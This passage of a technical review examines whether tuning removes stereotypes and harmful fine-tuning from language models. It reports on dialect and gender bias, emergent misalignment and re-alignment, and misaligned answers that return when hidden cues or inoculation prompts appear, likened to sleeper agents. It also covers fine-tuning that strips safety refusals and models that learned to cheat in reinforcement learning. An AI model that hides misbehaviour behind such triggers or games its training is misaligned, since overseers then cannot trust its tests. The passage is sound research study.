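Ablation removed most of the stereotyping in both cases, which suggests that the tuned model still encoded the association and used it to follow the 1950s instruction. Also ablating random directions would make the comparison stronger.

The 1950s prompt is a demanding and arguably unfair test because it calls for stereotypes, which a model trained on some history could produce even if it didn't otherwise stereotype people. The comparison also omits the original model's response to the same instruction, so it can't show whether tuning made the model more resistant. The result is good evidence that the tuned model retains the stereotype, but weaker evidence that it would apply it to someone's friend without being told to.

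A milder version of the test gives smaller effects. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) placed the same test items in different countries and years, without asking for stereotypes. All six models that answered the full set of variations chose the stereotyped option more often when the year was 1990 than when it was 2030. The increase ranged from 2.6 to 9.1 percentage points and was statistically significant in four models. But the models were asked which option "most people would consider typical", and a model could reasonably answer that people held more stereotyped views in 1990. Basu and Chakraborty accept that their test may measure knowledge of stereotypes.

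The strongest evidence against the repair is that it failed on an ordinary request for bedtime stories. Bouchouchi and colleagues asked Llama for bedtime stories and for short reading texts for English learners, both about people in the same professions. Tuning reduced polarisation in the reading texts from 0.28 to 0.08 but did not reduce it in the stories. In one sample from the tuned model, the nurse is a kind woman named Emma.

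The difference may arise because the tuned model mainly learned to write gender-neutrally. A reading text can avoid gender, and the model's sample text about librarians refers to them as "they". A bedtime story usually has a hero with a name and a pronoun. If this explanation is right, the stereotype would return whenever a text needed a particular person, but the researchers did not test it. Either way, the repair meets neither the standard for robust outputs nor the one for erasure.

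### Models that pass the standard tests

Large commercial models have had much more safety tuning than these three and do very well on direct tests of bias. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on ambiguous questions from BBQ, a standard bias test. GPT-4 correctly answered that there was not enough information 98 per cent of the time.

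They then gave GPT-4 and seven other tuned models the Word Association Test. On average, the models showed the expected bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Larger models tended to show stronger associations.

Bai and colleagues also had the models make small decisions, since a word list harms nobody by itself. In one, the model had to decide which member of a married couple, Julia or Ben, would lead a workshop on weddings and which would lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. It was less biased when asked about one person at a time, and agreed 91 per cent of the time that a female student should study science. The models refused about a fifth of the decision questions but none of the word lists, as one would expect if safety tuning had taught them to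 recognise certain kinds of question.

The word associations also predicted the decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in the association score, which runs from −1 to 1. This figure probably overstates the link, because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same conversation and may have made its decision consistent with the list it had just written.

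These models' outputs are clean on the standard tests, but they aren't robust. All eight were finished models, so the study can't show how much bias the tuning removed. It also can't show what GPT-4 encodes.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* used the same word test on 15 stereotypes, with and without letting the model reason before it answered. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.589 to 0.181. Reasoning does not change the weights, so the lower score can't mean that the associations are gone. It had no significant effect on associations that carry no social stigma, such as the one between "restore" and pleasant words. This suggests that the model used its reasoning to apply values learned in safety tuning, although the study did not examine the reasoning text. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly improved (0.519 to 0.491), so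 developers can't count on the effect.

A later audit, *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), claims that tuning moves bias from direct questions to indirect ones, but its results only partly support this. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on seven kinds of task. The models refused 16.1 per cent of direct questions that asked them to choose between groups for a role or resource, and 9.7 per cent of sentence completions, an indirect task. When they answered the direct questions, 98 per cent of their choices were stereotypical, compared with 81.5 per cent for the completions. If the bias had moved to the indirect task, the rate should have been higher for the completions. On another direct task, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the stereotype only 15.6 per cent of the time. The audit is better evidence that refusals depend on how a question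 looks than that stereotypes move in any one direction.

### Preference training and dialect

None of these studies of commercial models compares a model before and after its safety tuning. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which the team tuned from their pretrained versions. They used preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer when shown two. Their main dataset was a public Anthropic dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers.

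To measure covert bias, they showed the model tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in Standard American English, without mentioning race. The model then had to complete a sentence about the writer, such as "He is". For each trait t, the score is

q(t) = average of log [ p(t | African American English) / p(t | Standard American English) ]

If the model gives "brilliant" a probability of 0.002 after the African American English version of a tweet and 0.004 after the other version, that pair contributes log(0.002/0.004) = −0.69 to the score. A positive score means the model links the trait more with African American English. The test for overt bias used explicit racial labels instead of the tweets.

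Preference training barely altered the covert pattern. With one common method, Llama's trait scores rose by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031, so nearly every trait moved by the same amount and the differences between traits remained. The overt scores changed more, falling by 0.365 on average, and the change varied more between traits. Two other training methods, longer training, different preference data and examples translated into African American English all left the covert pattern much the same. Preference training changed Llama's biases even less when it followed fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

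Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more tuning, came closer to treating all traits alike. But it associated nearly all of them, good and bad, with Standard American English, so Barnhart and colleagues suspect that the extra tuning replaced one bias with another.

In the tests for covert bias, Llama linked African American English with both very favourable and very unfavourable traits, and Standard American English with neutral ones, both before and after training. It also linked African American English with less prestigious jobs, but this was clearest when the two sets of tweets differed in content, so their topics could explain part of the result. The preference data was about harmlessness in general, and perhaps few of its examples involved dialect. The study shows that ordinary preference training does not remove this bias as a side effect, but training aimed at dialect might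 still remove it.

A model with this bias fails even a standard that only requires clean outputs, if the tests include dialect. The study calculated its scores from the probabilities the model gives to its next words, so it measured an expressed association. It did not examine hidden states.

### When a model represents race too little

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found a case where making the model encode less about gender or race would probably make bias worse, even though this is an obvious remedy if tuning leaves stereotypes in the hidden states.

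One study compared the pretrained and Instruct versions of Llama 3 70B, which share the same pretraining. Explicit prompts asked how much the model agreed that black is related to words such as "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". An unbiased model should agree with almost none of the explicit statements and give "black" the negative word in about half of the implicit pairings. Tuning cut explicit bias from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent but raised implicit bias from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent.

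To find out why, the researchers looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the hidden states for "black" and "white" from the word-pairing prompts and inserted them into a new question, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. They then measured how much the insertion raised the probability of each answer:

race-blindness = (rise in probability of "color") − (rise in probability of "race")

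A positive score means that the model represents the words more as colours, and a negative score more as races.

| Word-pairing prompt | Pretrained | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" with no context | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| Prompt says the words are colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names associated with each race instead | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The pretrained model represented both meanings of the ambiguous words. The tuned model treated them almost exactly as it treated words labelled as colours, though it clearly represented race when given names such as DeShawn and Jake. The researchers suggest that a tuned model suppresses a biased answer only when it detects that race is involved, so it doesn't do so when it interprets "black" as a colour.

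The researchers tested this by making the tuned 8B model represent race more strongly, in two ways. They replaced its hidden states for the two words with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white", which reduced implicit bias from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. The replacement worked best in the early layers and did little after layer 18. They also fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 431 examples that treat the ambiguous words as racial terms, which reduced implicit bias to 42.4 per cent, below the unbiased level of 50.

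Training only the early layers also reduced explicit bias, from 61.1 to 11.5 per cent. Training all the layers reduced it to 0.5 per cent, but 16.8 per cent of that model's responses gave no clear answer, compared with 0.7 per cent before.

Part of the implicit bias may arise because the model reads "black" as a colour. It may pair the word with "revolver" because many revolvers are black, and with "guilty" because English has long used black for bad things. When the researchers used names, the tuned 70B model gave the negative word to the Black name only 38.5 per cent of the time, so it showed no bias against Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That standard is defensible for text that people will read, but under it the rise to 91.4 per cent does not show that tuning strengthened the model's negative associations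 with Black people.

The proposed mechanism is also less certain than the measurements. The researchers studied the hidden states of the 8B model. After tuning, this model still agreed with 61.1 per cent of the explicit statements, so it had not learned to reject open bias as the larger model had. The 431 training examples trained it both to recognise race and to discuss racial disparities, and either could have reduced the bias. Replacing the hidden states is a less ambiguous test of the mechanism, but it had a smaller effect.

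Still, both interventions reduced bias by making the model represent race more. Representing race is different from associating it with guilt, and a model may need to represent race to avoid expressing that association. An edit that erased race from the hidden states would score well on the erasure standard but might make the model's writing more biased. The Instruct model gives unbiased outputs on the explicit statements at 70B, but its word pairings fail the standard of robust outputs. Fine-tuning on the 431 examples improves results on both tests but moves the model further from erasure.

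### An older result about shortcuts

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* that debiasing BERT can make a bias easier to read from its hidden states. The biases they studied were shortcuts in training data, unrelated to social groups. BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, the answer was usually yes when the first sentence contained every word of the second, so BERT learned to rely on the overlap. That rule fails on "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

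One debiasing method trains a weak model that picks up the shortcut, then gives each example in the main model's training the weight

(1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability that the weak model gives to the right answer. With γ = 2, an example that the shortcut solves easily (p = 0.9) has a weight of 0.01, and one on which it misleads (p = 0.3) has a weight of 0.49. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the shortcut doesn't help.

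The best version of this method raised BERT's accuracy on misleading sentences with overlapping words from 38.9 to about 75 per cent. The researchers also measured how easily a probe could detect the overlap. They divided the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe by the number needed with one, so a higher ratio means the overlap is easier to detect. The ratio was 1.9 in pretrained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.8 after debiasing. Higher values of γ, which discourage use of the shortcut more strongly, made the overlap even easier to detect.

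Fine-tuning had added much of this information. Each debiased model came from fine-tuning pretrained BERT again on the same data with a different loss, not from training the faulty model further. Restarting in this way can therefore improve outputs and still leave the new model encoding more of the bias than the one it replaces. On a second dataset, however, two methods improved accuracy without making the overlap easier to detect.

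Mendelson and Belinkov say that easier detection is not necessarily bad. BERT may have needed to represent word overlap more clearly to stop relying on it, much as Llama seems to need to recognise race to avoid a racial stereotype. The debiased models produce more robust outputs but do worse at erasure.

### How much gender should a repaired model encode?

These results weaken the case for treating the models' remaining encoding of gender as evidence that the gender tuning failed. A model that knew only that most American nurses are women would probably still place "nurse" on the female side of the gender direction. Comparing against random directions is a useful check that a model encodes something, but a good model's results need not match those for random directions. The spread between professions also fell, and nobody has measured how large it would be in a model that knew the true statistics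 and held no stereotype beyond them. The remaining spread could mostly reflect accurate knowledge. It was also measured after only one fairly small round of tuning, and a larger or more varied dataset might have reduced it further.

Some tasks require a model to treat groups differently. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 37 bias benchmarks, give the example of military conscription in the United States, which applies only to men. They found that existing methods of reducing bias may make models worse at such tasks.

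*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models often recognise the relevant difference but treat everyone alike because that is simpler. Its method has the model identify the differences that matter before it decides, which improved results in ten models on four benchmarks. If that explanation is right, erasing the models' knowledge of these differences would have removed what they needed to answer correctly.

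This defence applies to the gender information the tuned Llama retains, but not to how the model uses it in bedtime stories. A fair writer would make some fictional nurses men. The tuned model assigned genders in these stories as unevenly as before tuning, and ablating the gender direction reduced the unevenness both in the original model and in the tuned model under the 1950s instruction. So the tuned model probably still used the surviving association when writing stories. A developer could reasonably leave gender in the hidden states, but would need to test the tuned model on the kinds of writing its users will request, because its scores on short sentences did not reveal the uneven genders in its stories.

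## Does further fine-tuning on good data undo harmful fine-tuning?

Studies have found that safety tuning often leaves stereotypes in place, but the models they tested had learned those stereotypes mostly in pretraining, from an enormous amount of text. A harmful association that comes from a few thousand fine-tuning examples might be easier to remove. The simplest repair is to train the faulty model further on good examples, which researchers call re-alignment. This doesn't require the developer to find the harmful examples or to have kept a copy of the base model.

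### How quickly the harmful answers disappear

The best evidence that good data can undo harmful fine-tuning comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code in batches of four. After 35 steps, or 140 examples, 0.1 per cent of its answers to their test questions were misaligned, a figure that came from a single ambiguous answer. This small amount of secure code was therefore enough to reverse the visible effect of the insecure code. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned after 35 steps.

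The two repairs differed more in their effect on the original fault, writing insecure code. The model that the team re-aligned with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one they re-aligned with health advice. The team suggests that data from the original domain does more to reverse the harmful training, while data from another domain mainly stops the harm from spreading to other domains. This difference would matter to a company with a coding assistant, because a model that no longer recommends robbing banks could still give users insecure code.

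Progress was also slower on a wider set of 179 prompts. Every kind of misaligned behaviour became less common, but some kinds took much longer than 35 steps and had not fully returned to normal after 180. The team used the scores of a model fine-tuned only on secure code as normal, because any fine-tuning increases some faults, such as making things up.

The internal features that drive misalignment also became less active during re-alignment. But when the team used health advice as the re-alignment data, the toxic persona feature stayed above its original level. This fits their suggestion that data from another domain suppresses the misalignment more than it reverses it. They also warn that other kinds of misaligned behaviour may not respond to such light training.

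A smaller test gave a similar result. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on dangerous medical advice and then on 1,600 questions and answers that were optimistic about the future of AI. The model's misaligned answers and factual errors both fell to about their original levels. The team had wondered whether training on hopeful accounts of AI would make a model behave better. A commenter objected that they hadn't tried text unrelated to AI, so the second round of training may simply have made the model forget the first. The OpenAI result gives this objection some support, because training on ordinary health advice also worked, and that advice contains no hopeful views of AI.

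A difference in style between the good and bad data can also make the good data seem more effective than it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-14B was trained alternately on good and bad financial advice, only 40 good examples cut misalignment sharply. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, so part of the drop could have come from a change of style. After the researchers evened out the data, the model still re-aligned quickly, but more bad advice could make it misaligned again, so re-alignment gives no lasting protection. The relapse alone doesn't show that a trace of the first harmful training survived, because bad data had also made the original model misaligned. Better evidence would be a re-aligned model becoming misaligned faster than the original did, just as the bilingual model relearned Korean faster than the English-only model learned it.

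All this evidence comes from a handful of models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It also found that models master the coding task before they become misaligned. The broad misalignment may therefore develop late and be unnecessary for the task, which would help explain why so little good data is needed to remove it.

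### Questions that resemble the harmful data

Dubiński and colleagues used far more good data, training GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chat requests with good answers. They asked the resulting models eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. For a harder test, they repeated the questions with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, so that the exchange looked more like the insecure-code data.

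After 10,000 good examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did about as well as the original GPT-4o on a truthfulness test. With the Python format, 0.41 per cent of their answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave none in that format. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-4.1, with a different set of good data, and in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, even after about 43,000 good examples.

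The repair is incomplete, but 0.41 per cent is only about one answer in 240. A GPT-4o model trained on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent good chat data gave misaligned answers 25 per cent of the time in the same format. Training on good data afterwards therefore seems to have removed most of the conditional misalignment as well. Misaligned answers at the remaining rate would still be a lot for a coding assistant that handles millions of requests, although the researchers measured that rate on questions chosen to bring out misalignment, which few programmers would ask.

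Much more misalignment remained in a study at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which Dubiński and colleagues summarise. The models had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning, in a set-up close to the one Anthropic uses for its products, and had become more broadly misaligned. The Anthropic team then trained them on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Misalignment disappeared from the chat tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task through a series of actions.

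In both experiments, the good data came from a different setting than the harmful behaviour. This difference was probably larger at Anthropic, because a multi-step task resembles a chat less than a question with an unusual answer format does. The training methods also differed, so the two figures don't show how much harmful behaviour will remain after training on a given amount of good data. But they show that a developer who repairs a model with chat data and then tests it only in chat may miss most of the remaining harmful behaviour.

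In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave maliciously only when a chosen trigger appears. Under some conditions, this behaviour survived further fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and training against prompts designed to provoke it. Conditional misalignment works in a similar way, except that nobody chooses the trigger, which comes from whatever happens to distinguish the harmful examples from the rest of the model's training.

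### Why a cue can keep its effect

Dubiński and colleagues propose that a model can reduce its loss on harmful data by shifting towards harmful answers in general and, at the same time, learning a further shift that applies only when the prompt contains cues from that data, such as a code template. GPT-4o seems to have made both changes when trained on insecure code, since its misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 per cent when the prompts evoked coding. Later training on ordinary chat has to reverse the general shift, but it puts little pressure on the model to reverse the shift that depends on cues.

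A small invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that the log-odds of a harmful answer are

−6 + g + c · x

where g is the general shift, c is the shift tied to the cue, and x is 1 if the prompt looks like code and 0 otherwise.

| Stage | g | c | Harmful answers, ordinary prompt | Harmful answers, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| After insecure code | 4 | 4 | 12% | 88% |
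| After some good chat data | 0 | 4 | 0.2% | 12% |
| After much more good chat data | −3 | 4 | 0.01% | 0.7% |

Every insecure-code example has x = 1, so training on them raises both g, the general tendency to give harmful answers, and c, the effect of the code cue. The chat data has x = 0, so training on it can change only g. Harmful answers to code-like prompts still fall from 88 per cent to 0.7 by the last row, because the model becomes more cautious in general. This nearly cancels the cue's effect but doesn't remove it, since c stays at 4 throughout. Training on secure code, which has x = 1, would lower c too, which fits the OpenAI finding that data from the original domain reverses the harmful training better.

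Real models have many possible cues, and Dubiński and colleagues offer the two changes as a hypothesis; they have not located them in the weights. One of OpenAI's experiments supports the hypothesized general shift. Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model then predicted various datasets. Its loss fell on every dataset of incorrect answers and rose on almost every dataset of correct ones. Training on good answers about nearly any subject would therefore weaken the persona, which may be why health advice repaired a model damaged by insecure code.

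If the hypothesis is right, a developer should choose good examples whose prompts resemble those in the harmful data. A direct test would be to fine-tune the insecure-code model on secure code and then ask it the standard questions in the Python format.

### Mixing good data with the bad

The hypothesis also implies that good data should work less well when it is mixed with the harmful data than when it comes afterwards. During training on a mixture, the model has to keep writing insecure code while behaving well in ordinary chat. It can do both by relying more on the cue. In the invented example, g would stay near 0 and c would rise to about 8, so code-like prompts would get harmful answers as often as they did with no good data.

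Dubiński and colleagues tested mixtures of the insecure code and the same kind of chat data they used for re-alignment, and the results for GPT-4o fit this prediction.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good examples | almost none | 0.41% |

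GPT-4.1 was worse in the Python format, with 31.2 per cent of answers misaligned after the 20 per cent mixture and 43.3 per cent after the 90 per cent mixture. Some misalignment appeared in this format even when only 5 per cent of the data was insecure code. OpenAI's 75 per cent threshold for detecting misalignment from insecure code came from tests without this format, and now looks much too high.

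More harmful data did not always make the models more harmful on a given question. When the researchers asked the models to name one wish, misaligned answers in the Python format became less common as the share of insecure code rose past a certain point. They trained six models at each of three mixing ratios to check that the drop wasn't due to chance. A developer who looks only at the average over all questions could miss a question on which a model trained on a smaller share of insecure code gives more misaligned answers than one trained on a larger share.

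The cue can also be something users write every day. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture of good chat data and bad advice about computer security. The model appeared aligned on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers when the researchers added "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner," the kind of request many people asking about security would make.

Most real training sets are mixtures, so a developer who finds a few hundred harmful examples in a large one can't assume the rest of the data has diluted their effect. The order of training seems to matter a lot. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training, and the much lower rate after 10,000 good examples suggests they are right.

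### Training under a prompt that excuses the behaviour

Another method, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt to the harmful examples during fine-tuning that presents the bad behaviour as requested or expected. The examples' answers stay the same, and the developer leaves the prompt out when people use the model. Because the prompt already accounts for the bad answers, fine-tuning should be less likely to make the model harmful in general. The developer has to add the prompt during the harmful fine-tuning, so this method can prevent misalignment but can't repair a model that already has it.

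MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in their reinforcement learning experiments. They say Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues got less encouraging results from ordinary fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. The models seemed much better aligned when tested without a system prompt, but innocent prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought misaligned answers back. The rate of misaligned answers reached 31 per cent with some system prompts. The innocent prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

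In a second experiment, the team mixed about 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions whose answers matched the life of Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format. Models trained on this data without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when asked in that format. The team then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten gave their name as Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time. When the team put the inoculation prompt back, the rate was close to 100 per cent. The rate was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

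It is hard to predict which prompts will act as triggers. When the team used a different inoculation prompt, about answering personal questions as a famous twentieth-century person might, the Hitler answers disappeared in ordinary use and returned only with very close paraphrases of that prompt. Results also varied between models that differed only in their random seed. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90 per cent of the time.

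Some of the difference from Anthropic's results may come from who wrote the training answers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, while Dubiński's team had so far used answers from other sources. To test whether this mattered, they trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, under an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the answers, the inoculation prompt later led to misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6 per cent, and similar prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning had no effect. Training on the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

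Anthropic's models also reasoned before they answered. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from wrong answers that included the writer's reasoning, such as a remark that the user wanted a wrong answer, it gave misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt 3.1 per cent of the time, compared with 18.4 per cent in the earlier experiment. Reasoning can't explain all of that drop, because the rate was only 6.3 per cent even when the researchers deleted the reasoning. Anthropic's tests also left out the inoculation prompt, so they didn't measure what happens when it returns. When the Anthropic team tried a version closer to ordinary fine-tuning, by rewriting the prompts of finished examples, misalignment came back, especially on agentic tasks.

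Dubiński and colleagues say that dilution, later training on good data and inoculation often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and also reduce it on prompts with cues, and they don't conclude that developers should give up on any of these methods. In the Hitler experiment, however, the inoculation prompt brought out the behaviour more often than the unusual format did in models trained without inoculation. They mainly advise testing with cues from the harmful data, but anyone without that data has to guess the cues.

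### Repairs that make a model less safe

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied deliberately harmful fine-tuning, which teaches a chat model to answer dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. This mostly removes a restraint that came from safety tuning, and the model probably learned much of the knowledge in its answers in pretraining. The team fine-tuned four open chat models on unsafe answers to 390 questions, then tried to repair two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with up to 950 examples from public safety datasets. They scored each model by the share of 1,900 unsafe test questions it answered unsafely.

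They compared six training methods for both the harm and the repair. Four train the model to imitate given answers, and differ in which small set of weights they add or change. The other two also use a worse answer to each question. One of these, direct preference optimisation (DPO), was generally the best repair. For each question it minimises

L = −log σ(β · [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

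Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer, p₀ is that probability before the repair began, β sets how strongly the comparison counts, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one, so the model doesn't have to copy the good answer's wording. Zhang and colleagues think this is why DPO carries over better to new questions, whereas imitation may teach the style of the safe answers more than a preference for safety. But DPO also damaged the models' general abilities the most, with a notable drop in Llama.

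The repairs worked best on models that had become much less safe, and sometimes made the others less safe. Llama originally answered 35 per cent of the test questions unsafely. LoRA training on the unsafe answers raised this to 74 per cent. IA3, which rescales some of the model's internal values, raised it to 52 per cent, and DPO, which was good at repair but poor at causing harm, raised it only to 41 per cent. Further training on safe data sometimes made the DPO and IA3 versions less safe. Gemma began at 2 per cent, and only ORPO, which combines imitation with a preference for one answer over another, made it very unsafe, at 80 per cent. When the team tried to re-align the versions of Gemma that had resisted harmful training, three of the six methods made them less safe.

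Zhang and colleagues say the Llama cases need further investigation. In both models, re-alignment backfired where there was relatively little harm to undo. Fine-tuning of any kind can weaken existing safeguards, and the preferred answers in these datasets only have to be safer than the alternatives, a lower standard than Gemma already met. If these factors explain the result, re-alignment is a poor precaution for a developer who hasn't measured any harm.

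The choice of good data also mattered. In a version of Llama made unsafe with ORPO, training on a smaller dataset that covered fewer kinds of harm only reduced unsafe answers from 74 to 63 per cent. Further rounds of harmful training and safe training with this dataset soon stopped making much difference, and the share of unsafe answers settled at about 77 per cent whichever kind of training came last.

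The team also tried to reverse the harmful training exactly by training on the same 390 questions with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. This was the most effective repair data they tested, but it did not return the model to its original state. Over five rounds of harmful training and repair, each repair left the model slightly less safe than the one before, and each round of harmful training had slightly less effect. The model's general abilities also declined modestly.

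The arithmetic of adapters helps to explain this. In these experiments, each round trained a new set of added weights and merged it into the model. When both rounds use LoRA, and leaving out the scaling factors, a weight matrix after one round of harm and one of repair is

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

where B₁A₁ comes from the harmful training and B₂A₂ from the repair. The repair does not delete B₁A₁. It adds a correction that makes the outputs acceptable on the good examples, and nothing in the training requires that correction to cancel B₁A₁ on prompts unlike those examples. A developer who has kept the harmful adapter separate can simply detach it, but anyone who downloads the merged model has only the sum.

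## Can an association be removed by changing the hidden states while the model runs?

A developer can edit a faulty model's hidden states each time it runs, without training it further or changing its weights. The later layers then compute the answer from the edited states. The developer needs example texts to compute a direction for the association. The developer can switch the edit off at any time.

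Steering shifts every text's hidden states by the same amount along a direction v, so a strongly stereotyped sentence may stay on the stereotyped side while a neutral one is pushed too far the other way. Directional ablation gives every text the same score on v, but other directions may still carry the association. Linear erasure has a stricter goal, which is to prevent any linear classifier from recovering the concept from the hidden states, whatever direction it uses.

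### What linear erasure guarantees

The standard method comes from *LEACE* (2023), whose title stands for least-squares concept erasure. Call the hidden state X and the concept Z, with Z = 1 for texts about women and Z = 0 for texts about men. After the edit, no linear classifier can predict Z better than a constant guess, which ignores the hidden state altogether. The paper proves that this holds exactly when every number in the hidden state has zero covariance with the concept:

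Cov(Xᵢ, Z) = 0 for every i

For a concept with two values, a linear classifier is unable to predict the concept from the hidden states exactly when both groups of texts have the same average hidden state. The classifier's average score for a group depends only on that group's average hidden state, so both groups then get the same average score. Individual scores can still vary around that average, but under a convex loss (the usual training losses are convex) this variation can't reduce either group's loss, so the classifier does best by giving every text the same score.

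Many edits would satisfy this condition, including one that replaces every hidden state with zeros. LEACE picks the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The formula first subtracts μ, the average hidden state, from a hidden state. W then rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened hidden states covary with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the original hidden state.

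With two groups, this turns out to be a close relative of ablation. Let Δ be the difference between the groups' average hidden states and Σ the covariance of all the hidden states. Ablating Δ, with scores measured from the overall average, gives

x − [Δ · (x − μ) / Δ · Δ] Δ

and, if Σ has an inverse, LEACE gives

x − [Δ · Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / Δ · Σ⁻¹Δ] Δ

Both edits move each text's hidden state along Δ and make the group averages equal, but they differ in how far they move it. LEACE sets the distance using Σ⁻¹Δ, which gives less weight to variation unrelated to the concept. In Hai and Li's theory, the best linear probe uses the same weighting. Four invented hidden states illustrate the effect.

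| Text | Original | After ablation | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, first text | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Woman, second text | (0, −2) | (0, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| Man, first text | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Man, second text | (−2, −2) | (0, −2) | (−1, −2) |

After either edit, the women's texts and the men's texts occupy the same two points. The mean squared change is 2 for ablation and 1 for LEACE. LEACE also preserves the tendency of the two coordinates to rise together, which ablation eliminates. Because later layers can recompute a concept, the paper also describes applying the edit at every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing.

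### What a linear guarantee leaves behind

Now suppose the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one group, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the other. Both groups average (0, 0), so the covariance with the concept is already zero, P is zero, and LEACE returns every point unchanged. Yet the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every point in the first group and −1 for every point in the second, so a classifier that can multiply them identifies the group every time. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could learn to compute something like that product, so an edit can satisfy the linear guarantee and still leave the model able to use the concept.

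Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, describe erasure against nonlinear classifiers as still largely an open problem. Their method searches for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not only their averages. In the four-point example, keeping only the first coordinate would make them match, since each group would then have one point at 1 and one at −1, but all the information in the second coordinate would be lost. Discarding more dimensions makes the erasure more thorough but loses more information, and Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no setting is best for every purpose.

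How much must a perfect edit lose? *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a bound. If the edited hidden state X′ carries no information at all about the concept Z, then

I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | Z)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the edited hidden state still carries about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the original that remains once the concept is known. If the four points are equally likely, identifying one takes 2 bits and the concept provides 1 of them, so the edit can keep at most 1 bit, which is exactly what the first coordinate carries. An edit that keeps u bits must reveal at least u − H(X | Z) bits about the concept, so keeping 1.5 bits here would reveal at least 0.5 bits.

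The proof of the bound assumes a finite set of hidden states, each belonging to only one group. Under that assumption, the minimum loss set by the bound is just the information in the concept itself, which is at most 1 bit for a concept with two values. The paper notes that for some data, every edit may lose more than this minimum. It also studies stored representations, not a model generating an answer. A developer is more likely to have difficulty because the concept is tied to something else the model needs than because of the bound.

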